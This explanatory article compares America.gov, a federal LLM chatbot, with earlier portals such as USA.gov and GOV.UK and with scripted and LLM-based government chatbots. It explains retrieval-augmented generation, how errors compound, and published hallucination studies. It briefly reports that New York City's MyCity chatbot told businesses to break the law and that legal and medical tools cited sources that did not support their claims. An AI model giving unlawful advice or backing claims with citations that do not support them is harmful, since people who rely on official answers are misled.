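# America.gov compared with earlier government portals and chatbots

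## What America.gov is and which systems came before it

America.gov is a United States federal government website where an AI chatbot answers people's questions using official government pages. President Donald Trump launched it in Washington on 29 September 2026 and signed an executive order the same day making it the intended starting point for the larger federal services people use online. Officials call this a digital front door, meaning a single website or app where people are meant to begin any dealing with a government.

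Governments have wanted to offer one place for government information and services for about 25 years. Their first attempts were portals, websites that gather links, pages or services from many government bodies. Visitors to a portal have to find and interpret the right page themselves. Some agencies later added scripted chatbots, which match each question to one of a set of answers that staff wrote in advance. America.gov uses large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write a new answer to each question, so no official has seen the wording before the visitor reads it.

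From 2008 to 2011, the State Department ran a site at America.gov that presented US policy and society to readers abroad. That site shares only its name with the present one.

### What a visitor could do at launch

FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026) reported that the home page opened with a chat box and the line "Whatever you need from the government, start here." Visitors could type a question or speak it. Speech worked in English, Spanish and French, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Visitors could also attach a file, such as a PDF letter from an agency, and ask about its contents. The chatbot replied with text and links to official pages, and visitors could rate the reply, copy it or ask a follow-up question.

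Users could not apply for anything through America.gov. Someone who asked about claiming Social Security retirement benefits would learn how early they could apply, whether they could do it online, where to go and what information to have ready, but they still had to make the claim elsewhere. Little had changed five weeks later, on 5 November, when FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) described the site as "mainly a switchboard".

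The chatbot also declined some requests, including some for financial, tax or legal advice. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, tried one of the site's recommended questions, about investing in a child's future. The chatbot first refused to give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed ways families usually save, including Trump Accounts. It later began to decline some political questions that it had answered at launch.

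Visitors needed no account. A privacy notice above the chat box said to "share only what's needed", but another line on the site said that answers improve the more specific people are, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances". According to the notice, the companies that supply the AI do not keep questions or answers. The site may store a response for up to two hours, labeled with a hash of the question (a code computed from its text) instead of the question's wording.

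That short-term storage may delay updates. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said on launch day that updates to government websites would be available to America.gov "immediately," which is a bit strong. If an agency changed a fee at noon, somebody who typed the same question, word for word, that another person had typed at 11:30 could presumably still get the old fee until 1:30. For most questions, the delay is harmless.

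America.gov's chatbot writes a single answer from agencies' web pages, where a search engine would return a list of links. The site's slogan is that it turns "29,000 websites into one", but the agencies' sites still exist separately, and the chatbot's answers link to them. FedScoop gives the figure as roughly 29,000 websites, while Oberoi gives it as more than 29,000 "official sources". A count of sites also doesn't show how many of their pages the chatbot can find and use.

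Gebbia also told the launch audience that America.gov is "trained specifically on one official source of truth", the US government. This wording is probably loose, because the models he named elsewhere are general-purpose ones trained on far more than government pages. According to the site, every answer comes from official websites and links to the originals, which fits a system that looks up official pages when a user asks a question.

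### Who built it, who runs it and whose models it uses

The National Design Studio (NDS), a White House design and technology team, built America.gov. The General Services Administration (GSA), which also runs the older portal USA.gov and the sign-in service Login.gov, operates it and hosts its infrastructure. Trump created the NDS and the post of chief design officer by executive order in August 2025, and Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, took the post. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the NDS's task as improving the usability and look of federal services, both digital and physical. Trump named Edward Coristine as the lead engineer on America.gov. Coristine had come to government with DOGE, the team Elon Musk founded at the start of Trump's second term.

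The National Design Studio lists TrumpRx, Trump Accounts and a site for federal employees' retirements among its earlier work. Most of those sites serve a single program, while America.gov depends on thousands of pages that other agencies write and maintain.

Gebbia told CNBC on launch day that the platform runs on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok. Google confirmed the partnership and the use of Gemini in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026). Scribner found that the site does not prominently identify its models. It was also unclear at launch how the government had procured them, and the White House did not immediately reply when FedScoop asked about the agreements or contracts. The procurement question is somewhat sensitive because Trump, at the launch event, thanked Musk as the person who first envisioned transforming government through technology.

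Neither NDS nor GSA takes over the services that people will eventually reach through the site. Mary Bati, the studio's chief information officer, told the program Fed Gov Today that they "don't own" those functions. In her example, the State Department will still decide who gets a passport, and America.gov will be a "doorway" to the department's back-end system, the software and records, unseen by the user, that the agency uses to decide and process applications.

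### Executive Order 14432

The Federal Register published Trump's order, number 14432, on 2 October (91 FR 63121). *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, quotes its main provisions. The order's purpose is to create America.gov as "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government". It gives the work to GSA, NDS and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda tell federal agencies how to carry out policy. The site is to be "the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online", according to a passage of the order that FedScoop quotes.

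A covered service is one with more than 100,000 users a year. The order excludes tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), and the intelligence agencies. These limits make the single point of entry much narrower than it sounds. Small and specialized programs fall below the threshold, and for many people a tax return is the one federal form they complete every year. However, the limits seem to apply to the services that agencies must connect, not to the questions that visitors may ask. The chatbot can point people to a program that the order does not cover.

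Section 2(c) of the order rules out "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people", so agencies would keep their own files even when people reach them through one site. Section 2(e) commits the government to making any "super intelligence" it uses with the portal accurate, reliable and transparent. The phrase means ordinary AI. A companion order, number 14434, directs the executive branch to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and keeps the old statutory definition.

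OMB has 90 days to issue a memo on how agencies should meet these requirements, which makes the deadline 28 December 2026 if counted from the signature. It does not appear to have published the memo by early December. The order also makes Login.gov the sign-in service for America.gov, in line with *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, a 31 August memo by OMB's director, Vought (2026).

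### The promised timetable

Bati called the September launch phase one. Phase two is meant to let people sign in and find a set of services ready for them. According to the site's "coming soon" page, they will be able to complete "forms, applications, renewals all in one place" by early 2027. Gebbia also said that in 2027 visitors would continue a process inside America.gov and track its progress. He described someone who changes their name after marrying and submits the documents without leaving the site.

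Bati expected the first online passport applications in December 2026, and the "vast majority" of Americans to have access by the end of 2027. If one of the showpiece services needs another year to reach most people, the promised "early 2027" is better understood as when some services will open than when the work will be finished.

Technologists who have worked in the public sector told FedScoop that the test would be whether the site made services easier to get, securely, and that the chatbot did not yet do this. Bati measured success similarly, by the hours that people save at home. NDS estimates on its website that Americans lose more than ten billion hours a year dealing with their government, "waiting, searching, repeating, timing out, starting over". The version that went live in September could mainly reduce the time spent searching.

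### Earlier front doors

Little of this ambition is new. The US government opened its first general portal, FirstGov.gov (now USA.gov), on 22 September 2000. According to USAGov's *History of Website*, the internet entrepreneur Eric Brewer offered to give the government a powerful search engine, and President Clinton gave officials 90 days to launch a portal around it. Within a few years, George W. Bush's White House was describing FirstGov.gov, a national telephone line and a publications center in Pueblo, Colorado, together as a single "front door" to government. It counted 209 million contacts with citizens through these three services in fiscal year 2003.

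The phrase "front door" appeared again in USAGov's *Opening the Federal Front Door* (2015), a post from the GSA program behind USA.gov. It asked why people found it almost impossible to get a single, straightforward answer from several agencies, and why they had such trouble tracking the services they had requested. Gebbia's promises in 2026 respond to much the same two complaints. President Biden's *Executive Order on Transforming Federal Customer Experience and Service Delivery* (2021) directed GSA to plan a redesigned USA.gov as a digital "Federal Front Door". None of these projects replaced the agencies' own websites or brought most applications into one place.

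GSA still runs USA.gov alongside America.gov, a chatbot created by executive order. USA.gov has a firmer legal basis because Congress required it in section 204 of the E-Government Act of 2002, according to USAGov's history page, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

Each of the other systems in the comparison did one part of the job that America.gov is supposed to do. GOV.UK, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) builds and runs, took over the content of separate departmental websites, whereas USA.gov mostly linked to them. Login.gov handles only sign-in. Its home page, *The public's one account for government*, offers one account and password for participating agencies. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for people who run businesses, put LLM-written answers on an official website three years before America.gov did. GOV.UK Chat is GDS's experiment with LLM answers based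 on GOV.UK pages.

| System | Start | Operator | Links to official pages | Answers questions | Signs people in | Completes services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA.gov | September 2000, as FirstGov.gov | GSA | Yes | Through staff at its contact center | No | No |
| GOV.UK | October 2012 | GDS | Yes, and hosts much of the guidance itself | Through written guidance | Through separate sign-in services | Many, in services that departments run |
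| Agencies' scripted chatbots | From the mid-2010s | Individual agencies | Yes | Yes, with answers written in advance | Rarely | Rarely |
| Login.gov | 2017 | GSA | No | No | Yes | No |
| MyCity chatbot | October 2023 | New York City government | Yes | Yes, with an LLM | No | No |
| GOV.UK Chat | First trials in 2023 | GDS | Yes | Yes, with an LLM | Not itself | No |
| America.gov | 29 September 2026 | GSA; NDS built it | Yes | Yes, with LLMs | Not at launch; planned through Login.gov | Not at launch; promised by early 2027 |

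At launch, America.gov did the same things as the MyCity chatbot, but for a whole country and across a far wider range of subjects. The plan is for it to do everything in the table. GSA can use a service it already runs for the sign-in, but completing applications depends on each agency's back-end systems, which neither GSA nor NDS controls.

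## Collecting government information in one place: USA.gov and GOV.UK

The answer to a question about government may be on any of thousands of agency websites. USA.gov leaves the pages where they are, indexes them and sends visitors to them. The UK instead rewrote the material on a single platform, GOV.UK, and closed the old sites. America.gov also leaves the pages with the agencies, but uses an LLM to read them for the visitor.

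These choices matter most when two official pages contradict each other. Visitors using an index have to notice the conflict themselves, while on a rewritten site an editor should have caught it beforehand. America.gov relies largely on software to detect it.

### FirstGov's index and its editors

Federal agencies had put up about 30 million web pages by 1999, according to Business of Government (2020), and people had to reach them through many separate agencies. FirstGov, later renamed USA.gov, offered a search engine and a subject listing.

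*FirstGov* (Fletcher, 2003), a case study for the University at Albany, describes how the portal's search worked. Software from Inktomi, Eric Brewer's company, collected pages from government websites and indexed them in one large database. When a visitor typed a query, the engine searched every word in that database in under a quarter of a second and returned links. The pages stayed on the agencies' sites, so visitors who followed a link left FirstGov.

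Orr (2000), in *FirstGov connects users to 27 million Web pages*, reported that GSA paid Brewer and his foundation one dollar, which got around the rules against gifts to agencies. Rival software companies complained that Inktomi would have an unfair advantage when the free period ended and the government had to buy a search engine. The watchdog group OMB Watch objected that the gift committed agencies to one kind of portal, whether or not it was the right one.

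Sources differ on how much the index held. Orr gives more than 27 million pages at launch, while Fletcher gives 47 million at launch and 35 million in December 2001, from more than 22,000 federal websites. *USA.gov*, a GSA page archived in 2012, gives 40 million. The sources probably counted different things, and America.gov's count of 29,000 websites may differ in the same way. If that count is roughly comparable with Fletcher's 22,000, the number of federal websites has grown during 25 years of attempts to unify them.

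An index also exposes whatever agencies have published. The day before FirstGov opened, Roger Baker, the Commerce Department's chief information officer, warned his counterparts at other agencies by email that their sites were about to become more visible. He told them not to post personal information such as Social Security numbers, which had already turned up on some federal sites. The council of federal chief information officers tried to get agencies to clean up their sites before the launch, with what Fletcher describes as varying success. America.gov also depends on agencies to keep their sites in order.

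Besides search, FirstGov offered a topical index and lists for particular audiences, so people could browse without knowing which agency they needed. In December 2004, Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported that the site had sections for citizens, businesses, nonprofits, federal employees and other governments. The program manager told GAO that many citizens do not know which services are federal and which belong to a state. FirstGov therefore also searched state websites and linked to state services such as motor vehicle departments. A good directory of this kind can help people who start with a mistaken assumption, for example by sending someone looking for a federal office that renews driver's licenses to their state instead.

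GSA launched a redesigned site on 27 February 2002. Rhem (2002) reported for the military's news service that the site's managers called it faster and more accurate than the pilot version. A Spanish edition, FirstGov.gov en Español, followed in October 2003. GSA later renamed it GobiernoUSA.gov and then USAGov en Español. According to an undated article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, GobiernoUSA.gov had 1.5 million visitors and the English site had more than 84 million. The article is a weak source, but if its figures are roughly right, the Spanish edition drew less than 2% of the visitors.

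### What Congress required

FirstGov started without a law or a budget of its own. According to Fletcher, its supporters collected money from 22 agencies to fund its first year. Congress then required a portal in section 204 of the E-Government Act of 2002, which directs OMB to work with GSA and other agencies to "maintain and promote an integrated Internet-based system" through which the public can reach government information and services.

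The section also sets criteria, which apply "to the extent practicable". The system should:

- arrange information and services by function or topic, instead of by agency, and direct them to groups such as citizens and businesses;
- work toward offering the services relevant to a given activity from a single point;
- combine federal material, where appropriate, with that of state, local and tribal governments;
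- protect privacy when it gives access to information that agencies hold.

Congress authorized $15 million for the system in fiscal year 2003 and "such sums as are necessary" for the next four years. Section 207 of the same 2002 act called for a public directory of federal websites, arranged by subject, and allowed human editors to help create it.

The act describes a system without naming FirstGov, so another site could fill the role. GAO accepted in 2004 that FirstGov filled it and generally met the criteria. GSA could presumably argue that the new site meets section 204 and then retire USA.gov without a change in the law. GSA would have to show that a chatbot serves businesses and other governments as well as individuals, and that it brings in state, local and tribal information.

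GSA does not appear to have announced any plan for USA.gov's future by early December 2026. Closing the site could hurt America.gov, because a chatbot built on agency pages needs sources like the short explanations USA.gov's editors write, which cut across agencies. USA.gov's staff also answer questions at a contact center. It may be more sensible to keep USA.gov as an edited directory and let America.gov draw on it, though the government would then still be running two main entry points to its information.

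### How many people used FirstGov, and how well it served them

GAO published these figures, which came from GSA:

| Fiscal year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 (projected) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unique visitors | 33 million | 63 million | 70 million |
| Page views | 91 million | 176 million | 200 million |
| Websites linking to FirstGov | 77,000 | 129,000 | 209,000 |

The number of visitors nearly doubled in fiscal 2003. Advertising can explain only part of the rise, because a national television campaign for the site began in June, with about four months of the fiscal year left. In all three years visitors looked at fewer than three pages each on average. This is roughly what one would expect of a site that sends people elsewhere, but traffic figures can't distinguish visitors who followed a link to another site from those who gave up.

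There is less evidence about satisfaction. FedTech's *The National Design Studio* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 13% of respondents said they would recommend USA.gov for finding information. The article doesn't identify the survey or give the question's wording, and some respondents may never have used the site. USA.gov also surveys its own visitors and avoids inviting the same browser again within 90 days of a completed survey, according to *USA.gov privacy and security policies* (updated March 2026).

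The same policy page says that USA.gov links to many websites that other organizations create and maintain, so a visitor who is satisfied with the portal may still go on to a confusing agency page. A survey about USA.gov can therefore record anger at pages the portal's staff do not control, or miss that anger because visitors have already left.

### GOV.UK rewrites the pages

The UK also began with portals. Directgov, which opened in 2004, served citizens, and Business Link served companies. Departments and hundreds of agencies kept running their own sites.

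In 2010 Martha Lane Fox, a co-founder of the travel company Lastminute.com and the government's digital champion, reviewed the Directgov portal. Her letter to the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude, *Directgov 2010 and Beyond: Revolution Not Evolution*, proposed a central team with absolute control over what users experience across the government's digital channels. The team would commission information from departments, and its chief executive would have power over online spending.

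The UK government created the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011, and a small team put a prototype of GOV.UK online that May. GOV.UK replaced Directgov and Business Link on 17 October 2012. All 24 ministerial departments had moved their main websites to it by spring 2013, and more than 300 agencies and other public bodies followed by the end of 2014.

GDS's editors started from user needs instead of simply copying the old pages across. GDS's guidance has writers state each need in the form "As a [kind of person], I need to [do something], so that [result]." The editors considered removing any page that met no need, or met one that somebody outside government could meet as well. For the rest, a writer drafted new text in plain English and an expert in the responsible department checked the facts. The team also chose a format to suit the question. A simple question, such as the date of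 the next bank holiday, got a page with the answer in large type, while a complicated one might get a guide in several parts or a tool that asked about the person's circumstances.

GDS and the departments then redirected each old address to its replacement on GOV.UK or to a copy in the National Archives' web archive. FirstGov never had an equivalent to these redirects. If the UK had left the old sites running, search engines would have kept sending people to them, and GOV.UK would have become one more source to reconcile with the others.

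Ministers estimated that closing the old sites saved tens of millions of pounds a year. The estimates are best treated as rough, because they depend on what the old arrangements would have cost if they had continued, which nobody could observe. The Design Museum in London named GOV.UK Design of the Year in 2013, and the site passed a billion visits within its first three years. The visits are limited evidence of quality, because people who needed official guidance had few other places to go.

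Specialists were less happy with the simplified pages. Tax advisers, including the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, complained that the pages left out conditions and exceptions that decided real cases. A short page that is correct for most people can mislead someone whose case is unusual, and who may not know that it is. In response, GDS divided the material between its own editors, who would write "mainstream" guidance for the general public, and departments, which would publish specialist guidance on the same platform.

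That restored much of the detail but also let the site grow. By 2024 the government said GOV.UK had about 700,000 pages, of which GDS's editors look after only a small part. Many of the others are news, consultations and reports rather than guidance. Still, GOV.UK has partly become what it replaced, a large collection of departmental material, though now with one design and one search box.

Outdated guidance returned as the site grew. Departments can mark a page as withdrawn, with a banner and a date, and keep it online as a record. Other banners identify policy documents from a previous government. GDS has also encouraged departments to audit their content and has linked related pages into step-by-step guides. The banners help people who open the page, but software that copies a paragraph from the middle may miss them. This is a problem for any chatbot that uses the site, including GDS's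 own GOV.UK Chat.

### America.gov leaves the pages where they are

No American body has the authority that Lane Fox wanted for the UK's central team. Under Trump's August 2025 order, the NDS is to "advise agencies" on cutting duplicate design costs and using standardized design (Federal Register, 2025). The order that accompanied America.gov goes further, requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). Connecting a service to the site does not require an agency to rewrite its guidance or close its old pages.

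Leaving information with the agencies has advantages. The NDS opened America.gov about 13 months after Trump created the studio, whereas GDS needed more than two years after GOV.UK's launch to move the agencies onto the site. A chatbot can use specialist pages that a central editor might have cut, and agencies that know a subject keep responsibility for describing it. One readable answer may also be better than FirstGov's list of links for somebody whose question spans three agencies.

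However, America.gov inherits any problems in the websites it draws on. Several agencies often describe the same program. The Social Security Administration handles much of the enrollment in Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, while a different agency runs the program, and both publish guidance. When a rule changes, each has to update its own pages. Congress tried to reduce such overlap with the 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act of 2018, which directed agencies not to create sites that duplicate older ones and to review and consolidate their existing sites. The 29,000 websites mentioned in America.gov's slogan suggest that this work is unfinished.

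Agencies also take pages down. In early February 2025, *The New York Times* counted more than 8,000 pages removed within a few days, after Trump's orders on gender and on diversity programs. A federal judge soon ordered health agencies to restore some of theirs. When a portal links to a page that has been removed, a visitor who clicks the link gets an error message and knows something is missing. A chatbot can draw on the next most relevant page and write an equally fluent answer, so the visitor may never learn that a better source was removed.

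Rewritten pages are even harder to deal with. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on autism and vaccines. The old version stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new version called that statement not evidence-based, although large studies in several countries had found no link. A chatbot that accurately repeated the new page would have misled parents without hallucinating (an LLM hallucinates when it makes a statement that its sources do not support).

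Scribner reports a promise on America.gov's website that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers. The promise does not cover mistakes by the agencies. Scribner also notes that users may still need to check important information against the sources the site cites. Checking can reveal that the LLM misread a page, but not that the page itself is wrong.

### Two official pages that disagree

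FirstGov itself is a harmless example. In October 2004, an archive of federal websites captured the portal's page of frequently asked questions (FAQ), which encouraged other sites to link to FirstGov and mentioned that "more than 107,000 websites" already did. Two months later, GAO published the figures in the table above, which included 129,000 linking sites for fiscal 2003 and a projected 209,000 for 2004.

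The FAQ's number falls between GAO's figures for 2002 and 2003, so somebody probably wrote it during fiscal 2003 and never updated it. The sentence was still technically true, since 209,000 is more than 107,000, which makes the conflict easy to miss.

Suppose a person had asked in December 2004 how many websites linked to FirstGov.

A directory or search index would have linked to both documents, perhaps with the FAQ first because its wording is closer to the question. A hurried visitor would have read only that result and taken its figure of 107,000, while one who opened both could have seen that only GAO gives years for its figures and preferred GAO's.

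A rewritten page would give everybody the same answer. An editor following GDS's approach would ask the portal's managers which figure was current, publish "a projected 209,000 in fiscal 2004" and redirect the FAQ to the new page. But the editor might instead decide that hardly anyone needs this number and cut it. People who did need it would then not find it, just as the tax advisers could not find their exceptions.

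**An LLM's answer** would depend on which passages the software found for it:

- With only the FAQ, it would probably reply that more than 107,000 websites link to FirstGov, and cite an official page that confirms it.
- With only GAO's report, it might give 209,000 and drop the word "projected", which appears in a note under the table.
- With both, a good answer would give GAO's figures by year, call the last one a projection and explain that the FAQ looks older. A bad answer might say "between 107,000 and 209,000", a range that neither document contains.

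The best of these replies is better than what most visitors would have worked out from a list of links. But the person asking sees only one reply and has little way to tell whether it is a good one. If the stale page gave an old income limit for a benefit instead of an old number of links, it could lead someone who qualifies not to apply.

Correcting the FAQ would fix the problem at its source under any of the three approaches, if somebody noticed it. America.gov could help find such problems in a way that FirstGov could not. GSA could ask the chatbot common questions, compare the passages it retrieves and send each agency a list of the pages that contradict one another. The agencies would still have to correct the pages themselves.

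## How a question becomes an answer: scripted chatbots and language models

The scripted chatbots that agencies adopted in the 2010s and the LLMs behind America.gov use government pages to answer people's questions in quite different ways. An ordinary question shows the difference: "My passport expired four years ago and I have changed my name. Can I renew by mail, and what does it cost?"

This person can probably renew by mail, for $130. The State Department accepts mailed renewals, on form DS-82, from people who still have their old passport, undamaged, and have never reported it lost or stolen. The department must have issued it within the last 15 years, when the holder was at least 16. If the name on it is out of date, the applicant must enclose a certified document showing the change, such as a marriage certificate or court order. Adult passports last ten years, so one that expired four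 years ago is about 14 years old, which leaves this person about a year to renew by mail.

Someone who has no document for the name change, or whose expired passport was a five-year one issued in childhood, generally has to apply in person and pay another $35. The department also renews passports online, but not for people changing their name. The answer "Yes, $130" is therefore right only under several conditions, and the question gives information about just two of them.

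### How a scripted chatbot would handle it

The staff who set up a scripted chatbot first list its intents, which are the things they expect visitors to want, such as "renew a passport by mail" or "find out passport fees". For each intent, they write sample questions and one answer. When a visitor types something, the software compares it with the samples and scores how well each intent fits. If the best score passes a threshold the staff have set, the visitor gets the answer written for that intent. If it doesn't, the chatbot asks the visitor to rephrase, shows a menu or hands the conversation to a person.

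Suppose the passport question scores 0.64 for renewing by mail, 0.61 for changing a name and 0.45 for fees. With a threshold of 0.6, the visitor gets the standard answer about renewing by mail, which was written months earlier and may not cover name changes or fees. With a threshold of 0.7, the visitor gets a request to rephrase, even though the question was clear. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers to the wrong question but increases the number of requests to rephrase.

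Staff could add an intent for people who want to renew by mail after changing their name. But the six yes-or-no conditions in the rules above make 64 combinations, too many for staff to write an answer to each. Instead, they write one general answer that lists the conditions, and visitors have to work out how it applies to them, much as they would on a web page.

A scripted system can also ask about the conditions one at a time. For example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers a series of fixed questions and then gives a conclusion. For rules as settled as those on passports, a well-maintained set of questions would probably be more dependable than an LLM. The drawback is the labor of building a separate set for every subject and revising it whenever the rules change.

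### Emma and the tax service's bots

The best-known federal example is Emma, which US Citizenship and Immigration Services put on its website in December 2015 and named after Emma Lazarus, whose poem is on the Statue of Liberty. The agency wanted Emma to handle simple questions that would otherwise go to its call centers. Emma answers in English and Spanish, often by taking the visitor to a page on the agency's website, and visitors can ask it for a live agent during working hours. Within about a year, Emma had nearly half a million sessions a month, and the agency later reported about a million interactions a month.

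The IRS began adding chatbots to its website and voice bots to its telephone lines in early 2022. That June, it began letting callers with verified identities set up payment plans through a bot, which goes further than anything America.gov offered at launch. According to the IRS, by September 2023 the bots had helped more than 13 million taxpayers avoid a wait and had arranged about $151 million in payment agreements.

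Both agencies' figures show heavy use, but they are weak evidence that people got what they needed. A visitor who rephrases a question three times can add three interactions to the total, and someone who gives up on a bot also avoids the wait for an agent.

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied Emma, the Interactive Tax Assistant and the Education Department's student aid chatbot in a 2022 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They found that such tools tend to present complicated law as if it were simple and can leave out exceptions, and that agencies did not do enough to tell users about these limits. British tax advisers made the same complaint about GOV.UK's shortened pages, and neither case involved an LLM.

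One advantage of scripted chatbots is that lawyers can read every possible answer before the public does. If an answer turns out to be wrong, staff can correct it, and the next visitor gets the corrected version.

### How an LLM finds its material

An LLM could answer the passport question from what it learned in training, but that information may be out of date, and the visitor would have no page to check. Government chatbots therefore usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and an LLM then writes an answer from them. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

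**Splitting.** Software copies the official pages and cuts them into passages, often a few hundred words long. It keeps the address of each source page so that an answer can link to the page it came from. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. For example, if the list of conditions for renewing by mail is split across two passages, the first may look complete even though the name-change condition is at the top of the second.

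**Turning text into vectors.** A second AI model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a visitor asks a question, the system converts it into a vector too.

**Ranking.** The software then measures how close the question is to each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

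cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that large numbers alone don't raise a passage's score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 usually means the texts have little to do with each other.

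Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the passport question becomes (3, 4), and the system holds three passages, again with invented values:

| Passage | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---:|
| Renewing an adult passport by mail | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Changing the name on a passport less than a year old | (5, 12) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |
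| Buying a national park pass | (4, −3) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |

The software easily discards the park pass, but it ranks the passage about recent passports slightly above the one the visitor needs. The State Department normally charges nothing to change the name on a passport issued within the past year, so an answer based only on the higher-ranked passage could tell the visitor that the new passport is free.

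Similarity measures what a passage is about, but this person needs to know whether a rule applies to them. The formula also has no term for dates. The fee for a passport book rose from $110 to $130 on 27 December 2021, and an official leaflet from before then would match the question just as well as the current page. Many systems add a keyword search or use another model to reorder the best candidates, and designers can favor newer pages. These measures help, but a newer page isn't always more authoritative, since it could be a press release from last month that may mention a fee only in passing.

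Differences between states cause similar mistakes. Passport rules are the same across the country, but income limits for Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, vary by state. Pages about Medicaid in Kansas and Missouri have nearly identical wording. FedScoop reports that, under its privacy notice, America.gov may use a visitor's approximate location. This could help the site choose the right state, but location estimates based on an internet connection sometimes put people on the wrong side of a state line, and some people ask on behalf of a parent who lives elsewhere.

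### How the LLM writes, links and filters

The system puts the highest-ranked passages, perhaps five or twenty of them, into the LLM's prompt along with the question and some instructions, such as to use only those passages. If the 15-year rule is in the passage ranked twenty-first, it is not included in the prompt. Passing more passages makes such an omission less likely but also adds more irrelevant or contradictory material.

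The LLM then writes the answer. Even with every relevant passage, it can drop the word "certified" or attach a condition to the wrong service. The State Department's page on renewing online sets a limit of five years since the passport expired, which matches "expired four years ago" more closely than "issued within the last 15 years" does. An LLM that mixed up the two conditions might reply that the visitor qualifies because fewer than five years have passed. The "yes" would be correct, but the visitor might then try to renew online, where the name change rules them out.

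Instructing an LLM to use only the passages doesn't erase what it learned in training, either. On launch day, America.gov called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which the administration had renamed the Department of War (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The old name could equally have come from an outdated official page or from the model's training, and a reader of the answer can't tell which.

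A system can add links by having the LLM mark which passage supports each sentence, or by attaching the pages it retrieved. With either method, a link may lead to a real government page on the right subject that does not contain the claim beside it. For example, the reply might give the $130 fee but link to the page about eligibility. Readers who click will see that the claim is missing, but an official address probably makes many people less likely to click.

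The last step is applying guardrails, which are rules or filters that block, change or refuse certain questions or answers. They can stop a reply on a forbidden subject, but they are much worse at catching ordinary false statements. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which also drew on official pages, advised businesses to break the law in replies that did not look improper. A filter that could catch such errors would need to check each sentence against the passages, which means repeating the LLM's work. Some systems do this, which makes their answers slower.

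### How small failure rates add up

A simple calculation shows why a system can work well at each step and still make many mistakes. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe America.gov. A complete answer to the passport question needs three facts: the conditions on the old passport, the document for the name change, and the fee. Assume that the system retrieves each fact with probability 0.95, that the LLM uses a retrieved fact correctly with probability 0.98, and that all these events are independent. The chance of getting one fact right is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and the chance of getting all three right is

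0.931³ ≈ 0.807.

That is about 81%. Out of a million such questions, about 193,000 would get an answer with something wrong or missing.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If all three facts are in the same passage, the system finds or misses them together, and the chance of a fully correct answer rises to 0.95 × 0.98³, or about 89%. Faulty answers fall to roughly 106,000 per million without any improvement in the AI. An agency can therefore improve the chatbot's accuracy considerably by putting the conditions, documents and fee for a service in one short section of one page.

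"Faulty" answers also vary widely in the harm they cause. An answer that omits the photograph delays someone by a few weeks, when the department writes back to ask for it. An answer wrongly stating that an eligible person can't renew by mail might lead them to pay a $35 fee and spend a morning at a post office. If an LLM can't find the fee, its answer may state this, which is much better than giving a made-up fee.

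### What tests of similar systems have found

Researchers have tested several systems that search for sources before answering, though none closely resembles a government chatbot. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. The tools use RAG on the companies' own legal databases, and the companies had advertised them as largely free of invented citations. The researchers found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool, counting any answer that was false or cited a source that did not support it.

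In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Kevin Wu and colleagues examined the citations in language models' medical answers. Even when OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the web, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Many of those statements may well have been true, but that is only partly reassuring for a government site, where links are supposed to let people verify the answers.

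Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers about the news from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Gemini, from the same family as one of America.gov's models, did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. But news is an unusually hard subject because facts change quickly and journalists grade strictly for missing context.

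Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, from December 2025, showed better results. Its search test consists of difficult questions that often require several pieces of information. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 84% of them correctly, compared with 64% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 75% for Grok 4.

These error rates should not be applied directly to America.gov, given the 20-point gain between two versions of Gemini. The legal and medical studies tested models that were old by the time the site opened, and an LLM of late 2026 reading one clear State Department page should do considerably better. Better models help less when a page is outdated or a passage is missing, although a strong one may detect that two fees conflict and search again. There is little evidence on America.gov itself. Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions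 and found both right and wrong answers.

### What visitors gain

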